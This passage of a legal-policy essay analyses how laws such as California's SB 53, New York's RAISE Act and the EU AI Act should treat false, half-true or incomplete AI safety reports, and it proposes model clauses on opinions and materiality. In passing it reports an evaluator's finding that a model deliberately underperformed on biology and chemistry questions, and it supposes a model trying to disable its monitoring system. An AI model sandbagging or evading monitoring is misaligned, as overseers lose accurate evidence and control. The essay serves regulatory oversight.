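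The word "or" should be enough to cover half-truths, given the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Thompson*. The ban also covers statements to any audience, including the confidential summaries that go to the state, the system cards on developers' websites and, on its face, a blog post or an interview with the chief executive. But it applies only to a "statement", so if California's courts follow the reasoning in *Macquarie*, which they don't have to, a developer that says nothing about a subject won't breach this clause, although it may breach the act's separate duties to publish and report.

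The limit on subjects is more serious. A developer could mislead the public about how often its chatbot encourages self-harm without making any statement about catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law might cover that, but SB 53 would not. The limit also matters for events like the break-in at Hugging Face, which California said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A misleading account of such an event would break the ban only if it counted as a statement about catastrophic risk, its management or the company's framework, and the developer would surely argue that it didn't.

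New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions", but only in or about the documents it required. Unlike California's SB 53, it mentioned omissions directly. Amendments in 2026 remodeled the act on SB 53, and its ban is now much closer to California's.

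Illinois also has a law built on the same elements, but a developer can't infer from that resemblance whether half-truths are illegal there, since the absence of one word decided *Thompson*. The answer depends on the exact clause Illinois enacted and on whether it applies to statements to the state, to the public or to both.

The EU AI Act has the broadest wording but covers the narrowest set of statements. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models, for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This power took effect on August 2, 2026, and applies to information the Commission has requested. Article 99 has a similar rule for replies to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. Neither provision covers what a company tells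 the public.

A rule against "incomplete" information would be impossible to meet in a general report on AI safety, because every such report leaves something out. The rule makes more sense for replies to the Commission's requests, because the Commission has to specify what information it wants, and the reply can be compared with that.

| Law | Operative words | Half-truths | Pure omissions | Audience |
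|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1014 | "any false statement" | No, unless false in context | No | Lenders and certain federal bodies |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Untrue statements, and omissions that make "the statements made" misleading | Yes | No | Anyone, in connection with buying or selling securities |
| Section 11(a) | The same, plus material facts "required to be stated" | Yes | Yes, if another rule required the fact | Readers of a registration statement |
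| Unfair Competition Law | "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practices | Yes | Generally only with a duty to disclose | The public |
| SB 53 | "materially false or misleading statement" | Yes, on its wording | Probably not under this clause | Regulators and the public |
| EU AI Act | "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" | Yes | Yes, within what the authority requested | The authority that asked |

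### One safety statement under three wordings

To compare the wordings, suppose a regulator asks a developer in writing for the results of all its biological-weapons tests. The model failed seven versions of the test and passed the eighth. The developer replies, "The model passed our biological-weapons test."

Under a ban on false statements, the case could go either way. The regulator would compare the reply to "I ate three", because an answer to a request for all results implies there are no others. The developer would compare it to Bronston's answer about his company, which was true but didn't respond to the question. The developer would have a much stronger defence without a specific request, for example if the same sentence appeared in a system card.

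Under a ban on false or misleading statements, the regulator does not have to win that argument. It needs to show that the seven failures were material and that the sentence misleads without them, which seems easy here. It could show this whether the sentence appeared in a reply, a system card or a press release.

Under the European wording, the regulator can point out that it asked for eight results and got one. It doesn't need to prove how anyone would have understood the reply. The table lists three other replies the developer might have sent.

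| Reply to the request for all results | "False" | "False or misleading" | "Incorrect, incomplete or misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model passed all eight versions." | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| "The model passed our biological-weapons test." | Arguable | Breach | Breach |
| A long account of hacking tests, with nothing on biology | Probably no breach | Arguable | Breach |
| All eight results, but without the date of one run that the regulator had asked for | No breach | No breach | Arguably a breach |

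It is unclear whether "misleading" covers the third reply. If the developer titled its document "Complete results of our safety tests", the title would be a misleading statement because tests are missing. Without such a title, the developer could argue that it had said nothing about biology. "Incomplete" covers the reply in either case. But it could also expose the developer in the last row to a fine, even though that developer has told the regulator everything important, because the EU provision doesn't mention materiality. The Commission might never fine anyone over a missing date, and fines have to be proportionate, but a developer's lawyers will still plan for the possibility.

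### The case for the narrow word

The main argument for banning only false statements is fair notice. Before filing a report, a company can check whether each sentence is true, but whether the report misleads depends on what a reader will infer, and careful people may disagree about that. American courts also apply the principle of lenity, reading unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. *Thompson v. United States* (2026), a law school note on the case of the same name, defends the Supreme Court's decision partly on this ground. It warns that under the government's reading, a single omission or an accidental misrepresentation to a bank regulator would probably have become a crime.

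The worry about accidents seems overstated, because § 1014 applies only to people who act knowingly and for the purpose of influencing the official decision. The broader point about notice is stronger, but the narrow word "false" provides less certainty than it appears to. Alito's cookie example shows that a literally true answer can be false in context, and he could find no clear line between such an answer and one that is merely misleading. A developer that relied on literal truth when replying to a regulator would therefore be taking a legal risk even under a statute like § 1014.

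The other concern is fear of prosecution. Burger worried that witnesses would be unsure how far they were responsible for a lawyer's poor questions, and would fear having a jury decide this under a vague idea like "perjury by implication". He cited a history of the offence which found that the main aim of early perjury law was to avoid discouraging witnesses from testifying. An AI developer might similarly publish less, particularly if much of its report is voluntary.

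But witnesses answer on the spot, under pressure, and may misunderstand the question. A developer writes its report over weeks or months, with lawyers and technical staff checking it, and can ask the regulator what a question means. It also can't avoid the risk by staying silent if the law requires the report. The fear is more reasonable where the penalty is prison. A drafter could sensibly limit prison sentences to knowing falsehoods and use the broader wording for civil penalties, as SB 53 does. Concealing material facts from the federal government is already a separate offence under 18 U.S.C. § 1001.

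A ban on misleading statements could lead developers to include everything for fear of being accused of leaving something out, and the experiments with long numerical reports suggest that readers would then miss the bad news. The law's wording should therefore allow challenges to a report that contains an alarming result but places it where hardly anyone will find it.

### Recommended wording

The following clause combines the parts of these laws that work best for AI safety reports:

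> When a developer communicates with the regulator or the public about the risks, testing, safeguards or safety incidents of its models, or about its compliance with its safety framework, it must not:
>
> (a) make a statement that is false in a material respect;
>
> (b) omit or obscure a material fact that readers need to avoid being misled by its statements, taken together and in context, even if each statement is literally true; or
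>
> (c) omit a material fact from a document that this law requires, or from a reply to the regulator's written request, if the law or the request calls for that fact.
>
> "Statement" includes a figure, chart, rating, test record or answer on a form.

Paragraph (b) follows Rule 10b-5(b) but states that literal truth is no defence, so a court doesn't have to infer it. "Taken together" prevents a developer from defending a report by showing that each sentence is true on its own, and "obscure" covers burying the result on page 212. A developer that gives the result a line in its summary should not be found to have obscured it.

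Paragraph (c) adapts section 11(a) and the EU rule. It covers the long reply about hacking that never mentions biology, and it applies even if the omission made none of the developer's statements misleading. The word "material" protects the developer that left out one date. But paragraph (c) covers only information that the list of required contents or the regulator's questions call for. If neither calls for failed versions of a test, a developer that says nothing about its biological-weapons testing can withhold those failures.

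The opening words extend the clause beyond catastrophic risk. A legislature could keep SB 53's narrower scope, but it should at least include safety incidents by name. Otherwise a company could give a misleading account of an escape by its AI agents and then argue that nothing catastrophic was at stake.

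## Safety judgements stated as opinions

The most important sentence in a safety report is usually a judgement, such as "We believe the risk is low." If the company believes this, the sentence is true in a sense, even if the risk turns out to be high. A developer could therefore put "we believe" in front of its most doubtful claims and hope to escape any ban on false or misleading statements. The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether this works in *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a case about a company that said it believed it was obeying the law.

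### Three ways an opinion can break the law

Omnicare was the largest provider of pharmacy services to American nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement saying that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others were lawful. It added caveats, including that the federal government had "significant concerns" about some of the manufacturers' rebates to pharmacies. The government later sued Omnicare. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued too, under section 11 of the Securities Act, which doesn't require proof of intent. They claimed that the rebates were illegal kickbacks and that Omnicare's statements about compliance had been false and misleading, but said they weren't alleging fraud.

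The Sixth Circuit allowed the claim because it thought an opinion could count as a false statement of fact just by being wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor launched a sharper one last month, her statement is false. But if she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and does believe it, her statement is true.

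But the Court found three ways in which an opinion can still break the law:

- **The speaker doesn't hold it.** If the chief executive knows that her televisions rank second, she has made a false statement about her own belief.
- **It contains a false fact.** She might say that she believes her televisions are the best because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If there is no such technology, that part is false.
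- **It omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would assume.** A company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer may mislead investors, who expect some real legal inquiry behind such a statement. The same applies if its lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that the federal government disagreed.

The third route has limits. An opinion need not mention every fact against it, because readers know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company can leave out the doubts, even if the junior lawyer later proves right. A court must also read the opinion together with any caveats around it, and the person suing must identify the specific facts that the company left out. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether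 the funds had identified such facts. The funds' strongest candidate was a warning from one of Omnicare's lawyers that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk".

*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so it doesn't bind a court interpreting SB 53. But the Court also relied on the general law of misrepresentation, which is stricter with speakers who know much more than their audience. It cited an English case from 1884 in which the seller of a hotel had described the occupant, who was behind with his rent, as "a most desirable tenant". Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that when the side that knows the facts best states an opinion, it implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. An AI developer reporting to a regulator is in much the same position as the seller.

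The table applies the Court's reasoning to a developer that writes "We believe the risk is low."

| What the regulator later learns | Breach? |
|---|---|
| The staff who assessed the risk thought it was high, and so did the executives. | Yes. The company didn't hold the opinion. |
| The sentence went on "because no outside tester got past our safeguards", but one had. | Yes. It contained a false fact. |
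| Nobody had tested the model for this risk. | Probably. Readers would assume some testing. |
| A government institute had tested the model and told the company that the risk was high. | Probably. Readers would assume that the opinion fitted what the company knew. |
| One junior tester disagreed with six senior colleagues. | Probably not. |
| The risk turned out to be high, although the company had investigated it properly. | No. |

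A drafter should not adopt one part of *Omnicare*, the Court's statement that a speaker who disbelieves her own opinion isn't liable if it happens to be correct. That makes sense for a seller's opinion about its televisions, since the buyer gets what the seller promised. But a low risk rating is very hard to prove wrong, because a year without a catastrophe is likely even if the true risk is several times higher than the developer said. A developer that privately thought the risk was high could nearly always argue that its public rating had been right.

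### What recent risk ratings imply

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states, "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold." It adds that OpenAI could not rule out that the model reached the threshold and was therefore treating it as High. Critics later disputed whether its safeguards were adequate.

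The sentence about definitive evidence would be very hard to prove false, because almost any evidence short of a real attack leaves some doubt. It is more useful to ask what inquiry the sentence implies. A reader would probably assume that OpenAI had run tests that could have settled the matter but didn't. The rest of the system card corrects that assumption. The model was the first to meet OpenAI's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. On the most realistic of them, it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lack the defences of a hardened target, so even perfect scores would not have been definitive evidence.

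The card also includes evidence that the model falls short of the threshold. Irregular, an AI security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. The sentence would have been misleading if OpenAI had left out contrary evidence, such as an internal exercise in which the model broke into a well-defended network by itself. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened.

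OpenAI makes a stronger claim about AI self-improvement, that its results show "we can rule out High", which here means the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. Stronger wording implies more inquiry. The Court in *Omnicare* similarly said that a chief executive who states a belief that she has "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" implies more checking than one who states a belief that she has enough to meet demand. OpenAI's claim relies on two tests, one of changes to its own code and one of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. A reader would assume that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability and that the model had tried to succeed. Under another heading, the card reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology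 or chemistry. That doesn't show that it underperformed on the self-improvement tests, but a regulator would want to know how OpenAI had checked for this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the catastrophic risk from misalignment (roughly, the model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. This implies that someone investigated the incidents and considered how many similar ones the company might have missed. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked which period, models and types of evaluation Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that the three incidents it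 had found were the only ones. Readers can't tell how reassuring the 141,006 figure is without knowing which runs it includes, although its exactness suggests a thorough review.

The difference between "low" and "very low" is also hard to judge. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from an earlier Mythos model as very low but higher than for previous models, whose risk it had also called very low. The same words therefore described two different levels of risk. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, which had said "low" where the body said "very low". That error made the risk sound worse than the company thought it was, so it was unlikely to make a regulator complacent. But even a rough probability would have made the rating easier to check.

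A sincere rating can also rest on an assumption that later turns out to be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that ended in April 2026 and that the company disclosed in August. A developer might rate its biological-weapons risk during such a gap, assuming that the filters were working everywhere. Under *Omnicare*, whether the rating was misleading would depend on what the developer knew at the time and whether it had made the checks a reader would expect.

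### A correct opinion with weak support

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish it.

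Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer the survey offered was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even unanimous answers of "Unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use.

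METR (2026) also found a problem with a factual sentence supporting the opinion. Anthropic had written, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five participants had initially given other answers. Anthropic had disclosed this in its system card and followed up with them, but one never directly answered the question, so METR called the sentence "not accurate". METR had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

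*Omnicare*'s second route covers this kind of sentence, although a court would also have to find the error material. Anthropic had itself made a similar correction to its April risk update three days after publishing it, clarifying that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A regulator that finds a risk rating too subjective to challenge can still check the facts the developer offers to support it.

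### Vague assurances

Courts often dismiss claims as puffery, meaning talk so vague or boastful that no reasonable person would rely on it. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), a federal appeals court in New York treated a bank's description of its risk management as "highly disciplined" as puffery. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court noted that a hypothetical chief executive's claim about television resolution wasn't puffery, because someone could verify it.

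A developer might likewise defend "Our safeguards are robust" as puffery. That defence is fairly convincing for an advertisement, because buyers expect companies to praise their products, but weaker for a report that the law requires. The regulator has asked for the company's assessment and may have no other source of information about the safeguards, so it has good reason to take the answer seriously. The words may also have consequences under the developer's own framework. OpenAI's system card states that its cybersecurity safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This records a finding by the company's safety advisory group, though the same words might sound like puffery elsewhere. The group relied on an internal report with details that OpenAI considered unsuitable for publication. A regulator could ask for that report and check whether it supports the finding.

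Vagueness should not be a legal defence for an assurance in a required report if the developer lacked the basis that the regulator would reasonably expect. One objection is that a specialist agency should be harder to fool than an ordinary investor and can always ask what "robust" means. The agency has good reason to ask, but that shouldn't excuse the developer. Without a clear rule, the agency would have to spend its time turning slogans into claims it can test.

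### Will developers just write boilerplate?

Omnicare warned the Court that companies would stop sharing opinions if they could be held liable over the basis for them. The Court replied that companies have a strong incentive to keep talking because they want to sell their shares, and that they could avoid liability by explaining the basis of an opinion or making clear how tentative it was. Justice Scalia, who agreed with only part of the decision, doubted that this would help. He mocked the alternative wording, "In my highly tentative estimation?", and argued that readers already understand "I believe" to mean that the speaker is uncertain.

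His concern also applies to AI reports. A lawyer could attach the same sentence to every rating: "This judgement reflects a range of internal and external evaluations and is subject to uncertainty." It would be true of nearly any model, so the regulator would learn nothing from it. A disclosure rule therefore has to require specifics. If an explanation could appear unchanged in the report on a different model, the developer hasn't explained its judgement of this one.

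Some evidence suggests that detailed explanations are useful. METR could identify the weaknesses of the staff survey because Anthropic disclosed that it relied on one and shared the questions. If the company had written only "very low", METR would have had much less to criticise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of the company's August report but found a good deal of new information in it. But that report ran to 186 pages, and a reader could easily miss an important caveat. The explanation should therefore be short and appear beside the judgement, with the details elsewhere.

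Scalia also asked whose idea of an adequate investigation should count, the speaker's or the reader's. This is a serious problem in AI safety, where competent people disagree about how much testing is enough. But if the developer has to state what it did, the regulator doesn't need to guess, and the two can argue openly about whether it was enough.

### A rule for risk judgements

The definition of "statement" in the recommended prohibition should include opinions. The law should then add a separate duty:

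> A developer that gives a judgement about a model's risks, abilities or safeguards in a document that this law requires must state beside it:
>
> (a) the main evidence and reasoning behind it, including any important gap in the testing;
>
> (b) the strongest evidence against it;
>
> (c) how confident the developer is, and what any rating such as "low" means; and
>
> (d) any serious disagreement among the people who assessed the risk.
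>
> A judgement that the developer does not hold is a false statement, even if it later proves correct.

Requiring AI developers to disclose the basis for their safety opinions goes further than *Omnicare*, which requires a company to reveal the basis of an opinion only if silence would mislead. The extra burden seems reasonable because the regulator can't rerun most of the developer's tests and may have to decide quickly whether to intervene.

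Disagreement should count as serious if someone with relevant expertise or responsibility would have given a materially different rating and still held that view when the company made its decision. The lone junior lawyer in the Court's example probably wouldn't qualify, but the head of biological testing would. The report needn't name the dissenter. Managers may discourage staff from putting objections in writing, which is one reason to protect candid reports made in good faith.

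Developers have already published this kind of information voluntarily. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low, and was released with an internal review and an independent review by METR. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. It also says the company holds its judgement about novel chemical and biological weapons "with some uncertainty".

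For the model that failed seven versions of a biological-weapons test before passing the eighth, an entry that follows the rule might read:

> We believe the risk is low, by which we mean less than a 1% chance that the model contributes to a catastrophic biological attack in the next year. Our main evidence is that the model passed the eighth version of our test. The strongest evidence against our view is that the model failed the first seven versions, and we have not repeated the eighth. We are moderately confident. Two of our five biology reviewers would have rated the risk as medium.

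The company can still call the risk low, but the regulator now knows to ask why the company trusts the eighth version more than the other seven.

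## Deciding which facts are material

A developer accused of a half-truth can admit that it left a fact out and argue that the fact didn't matter. Since the recommended prohibition covers only material facts, this defence would decide many cases. The outcome could depend on whether the law defines a material fact as one that matters to an investor, a consumer or an official.

### What matters to an investor

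The U.S. Supreme Court set out the usual test for materiality in securities law in *TSC v. Northway* (1976) and extended it to securities fraud in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The same fact can matter more or less depending on what else the reader knows. For example, someone who has heard only that a model passed its biological-weapons test learns more from hearing about an earlier failure than someone who already knows about six others.

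Basic, a manufacturer of heat-resistant materials, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was discussing a merger. It was, and shareholders who had sold before the merger announcement sued. The Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that merger talks couldn't be material until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. It said the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude. A merger is so important to a small company that talks can be material even if most such talks fail.

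The Court also rejected two excuses that AI developers might try. The first was that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. The Court thought investors could understand that mergers can fall through. A developer could make the same argument about a preliminary test result, but it should disclose the result and call it preliminary. The second excuse was that the talks had to stay secret. The Court replied that the need for secrecy doesn't make a fact unimportant. A developer whose test result contains dangerous biological details should therefore ask to submit it in confidence rather than call it immaterial.

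*Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) was about weak evidence of harm. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that allegedly brought in about 70% of its sales. According to the investors who sued, researchers had told the company about more than 10 patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and had pointed it to studies linking zinc to the same injury. Matrixx still predicted rapid growth and called the reported link "completely unfounded and misleading". It argued in court that such reports can't be material until they are numerous enough to be statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation.

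The Court unanimously let the case proceed. It noted that doctors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, partly because some harms are too rare to produce significant results, and that reasonable investors might do so too. But it didn't require companies to disclose every report of harm. The FDA recorded nearly 500,000 such reports in 2009, and whether one is material depends on its source, content and context.

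This reasoning fits AI testing well. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring system once in 10,000 test runs. One attempt is weak evidence of how often this would happen in use, but it shows that the model is capable of trying. A regulator would want to know about the attempt and its context, such as whether a tester had told the model to do it.

### What matters to an official

Juozas Kungys gave a false date and place of birth when he applied for American citizenship, and the government later tried to revoke it. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a misrepresentation to officials is material if it has a natural tendency to influence their decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury* explains that the misrepresentation need not have actually influenced the decision. A safety regulator using this test would not have to prove what it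 would have done if it had known the truth.

Under this test, some lies are still immaterial. Justice Scalia, in a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, thought the government had not shown that Kungys's lie about his date and place of birth was material. He reasoned that those facts had no bearing on whether Kungys qualified for citizenship, and that nothing showed the truth would have led officials to a fact that did. By the same reasoning, a seemingly minor fact can be material if it would lead a regulator to an important one. The number of test versions a developer ran may look like an administrative detail, but a regulator who learns that there were eight, when the developer reported only one, will ask about the other seven.

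The test for government payments is stricter. Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016) describes a patient who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic that employed unlicensed, unsupervised staff. Her parents sued the clinic's owner under the False Claims Act. The clinic had billed the state using codes for particular job titles without disclosing that it was breaking staffing rules. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court treated those bills as misrepresentations but called the materiality test "demanding". As the Yale Journal on Regulation reports, the government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. If it knowingly pays in full despite a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was immaterial.

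Courts still struggle with *Escobar*, according to Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro's *Escobar at Ten*, and *Escobar* would be a risky model for AI reporting. If an agency accepted incomplete reports for two years, developers could argue that the missing facts didn't matter, even if the agency had only lacked the staff to follow up.

Even the *Kungys* test could excuse omissions if a regulator has few powers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' confidential summaries, but SB 53 doesn't let it block a model's release. A developer might argue that an omission from a summary couldn't have influenced any decision, because the office had none to make. A reporting law should therefore define "decision" to include opening an inquiry, asking a further question or alerting another authority.

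### How many AI incidents reach investors

Two studies from 2026 compared AI incidents with the documents that companies file for investors. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, began with 1,389 incidents from a public database compiled from media reports. They matched 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's main securities filings from the following 12 months.

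| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The filing identified the incident | 4 |
| It mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation, but did not clearly identify the incident | 3 |
| It discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the technology and the harm involved. Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had large financial effects or legal consequences. For example, Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI were in those rows.

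An investor who read only the filings would have learned about very few of these incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla didn't assess whether any incident was material to investors, so the study doesn't show that the companies broke the law. Some incidents probably weren't material, and companies may have disclosed others in press releases or on their websites. The sample also left out incidents that never made the news and 243 that involved private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the seven were among the 42 severe incidents and four were among the 215 least serious, but these numbers are too small to show whether severity made a difference.

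*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents. AI models did most of the classification, though their labels agreed closely with a human's on samples. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed the risk type neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes or to the spread of reliable information. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no risk of that type before or afterwards. One would expect roughly this pattern from a materiality test based on what matters to investors.

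### Choosing the reader for AI reports

The investor's view fails for catastrophes, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Its supporters argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits and lost sales. That argument works fairly well for a product like Zicam, whose customers can stop buying it. But suppose that a hidden flaw creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $5 trillion, and that the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm to the world is $5 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $500 million, or 0.1% of their investment. Because that share is so small, a reasonable investor might ignore the flaw even though a reasonable regulator would not.

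Whether a fact would matter to consumers is a better test of materiality for claims about harm to users. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded details of testing and safeguards from seven chatbot developers in 2025. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child would want to know how the chatbot responds to talk of self-harm. But someone choosing a coding assistant has little reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen, and few customers could interpret the test results.

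For catastrophic risks, the law should therefore judge materiality from the perspective of the safety regulator, who acts for the people who would be harmed. Because a cautious official may think everything is important, the test should be what a reasonable official with relevant expertise would consider important. An agency then couldn't make a trivial fact material by claiming afterwards that the fact mattered.

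### An omission that changes the decision

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards whenever it estimates a greater than 5% chance that a model can help build a biological weapon. This threshold makes sense if missing a real danger would be 19 times as bad as requiring the safeguards unnecessarily, because a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. The threshold should fall to 1% if missing the danger would be 99 times as bad, just as in *Basic* a smaller probability matters when the event would have greater consequences.

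The developer's filing supports an estimate of 3%, but it omits an alarming test result. Suppose that 80% of models with the dangerous ability would produce this result, compared with 25% of models without it. The result is then 80 / 25 = 3.2 times as likely if the ability exists. To include it, the regulator converts the 3% into odds, multiplies by 3.2 and converts back:

Odds before: 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 0.031

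Odds after: 0.031 × 3.2 ≈ 0.099

Chance after: 0.099 / 1.099 ≈ 9%

The regulator would have required the safeguards if it had seen the result, so the omission is clearly material. The table changes the numbers.

| Estimate from the filing | How many times as likely the omitted result is if the ability exists | Threshold | Estimate with the result included | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
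| 3% | 3.2 | 5% | 9.0% | Yes |
| 3% | 3.2 | 10% | 9.0% | No |
| 6% | 3.2 | 5% | 17.0% | No, the safeguards already apply |
| 1% | 3.2 | 5% | 3.1% | No |
| 3% | 1.5 | 5% | 4.4% | No |
| 3% | 1.1 | 5% | 3.3% | No |

Only the last omission is plainly immaterial, since hardly any official would act differently at 3.3% than at 3%. A regulator with a 10% threshold would probably ask for another test if its estimate rose to 9%, and one whose estimate rose from 6% to 17% might want stronger safeguards. Those omissions would have a natural tendency to influence an official even though they leave the main decision unchanged. The rows that end at 3.1% and 4.4% could be argued either way.

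It is also a mistake to judge omissions one at a time. Suppose the developer whose model failed seven versions of a test before passing the eighth reports only the pass, and the filing supports a 3% estimate that the model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model fails each version 80% of the time, that a safe model fails half the time because the test is unreliable, and that the results are independent. Each failure is then 1.6 times as likely if the model is dangerous. Adding one failure to the filing raises the estimate to 4.7%, which is still below the threshold. Adding all seven multiplies the odds by 1.6⁷, or about 27, and raises the estimate to 45%. The developer could truthfully say that no single failure would have changed the decision, even though all seven together would have.

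Regulators rarely have estimates this precise, but the calculation helps clarify what a disagreement is about. A developer that calls the omitted result immaterial has to argue that the test is uninformative, that the other evidence is very reassuring, or that the regulator wouldn't act until the risk was much higher.

### Hindsight, unknown thresholds and trivial detail

After a disaster, nearly any omitted warning will look important. A court should therefore judge materiality by what the developer knew or should have known when it filed the report. The developer's own reaction is useful evidence of what it knew. In *Basic*, the Court suggested looking at things like board resolutions and instructions to bankers to judge how serious merger talks were. Similarly, a developer that called an emergency meeting or postponed a launch because of a test result would struggle to argue later that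 the result was trivial.

Developers may also not know the regulator's threshold. Suppose a developer thinks the threshold could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, with every value equally likely. An omitted result that raises the estimate from 3% to 9% then has about a 75% chance of changing the decision, while one that raises it from 3% to 3.3% has about a 4% chance. The *TSC* test requires only a "substantial likelihood", so the developer can tell these two cases apart without knowing the exact threshold. Publishing the threshold would give developers more certainty, but a dishonest developer would then know how much it had to hide. A regulator could instead publish worked examples and answer developers' questions before they file.

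The *TSC* Court worried that a low standard would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The recommended ban on obscuring material facts would discourage AI developers from burying regulators in the same way, and regulators can help by not treating every missing detail as a violation.

### An open standard or a list

In *Basic* and *Matrixx*, the Supreme Court rejected fixed rules for materiality, reasoning that any such rule will include too much or too little. But the companies in those cases wanted rules that would have let them withhold anything below a threshold, whereas a list of facts that are always material would require disclosure. The worst direct effect of such a list is that developers sometimes report something unimportant, and it makes clear what they must include.

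In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) define material AI incidents. Their examples include major service outages and losing access to an essential model supplied by another company. These examples suit investors, but a safety regulator would need a different list.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the items should be specific. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a less successful case, in which the association between companies' cybersecurity warnings and later breaches weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to issue such warnings regardless of their exposure. Mine operators had to report what had happened at their mines, whereas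 almost any company can say that it might be hacked.

A list alone would soon become outdated, and developers could design their tests around it. An open standard alone would leave even the obvious cases to lawyers. The best option is a short list backed by an open standard:

> A fact is material if, when the developer made the statement, there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable official responsible for the risk would have considered it important in deciding whether to act, investigate or seek more information. For a public statement about risks to users, a fact is also material if a reasonable user would have considered it important. Omitted facts are assessed together. The following are always material: (a) failed or abandoned versions of a test whose result the developer reports; (b) a result that reaches a danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework; (c) a known,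 unfixed way around a safeguard the developer relies on; and (d) a warning from a government body or outside evaluator that a risk is materially higher than the developer states. A fact may be material even if it is not on this list, is not statistically significant or would not affect the developer's finances.

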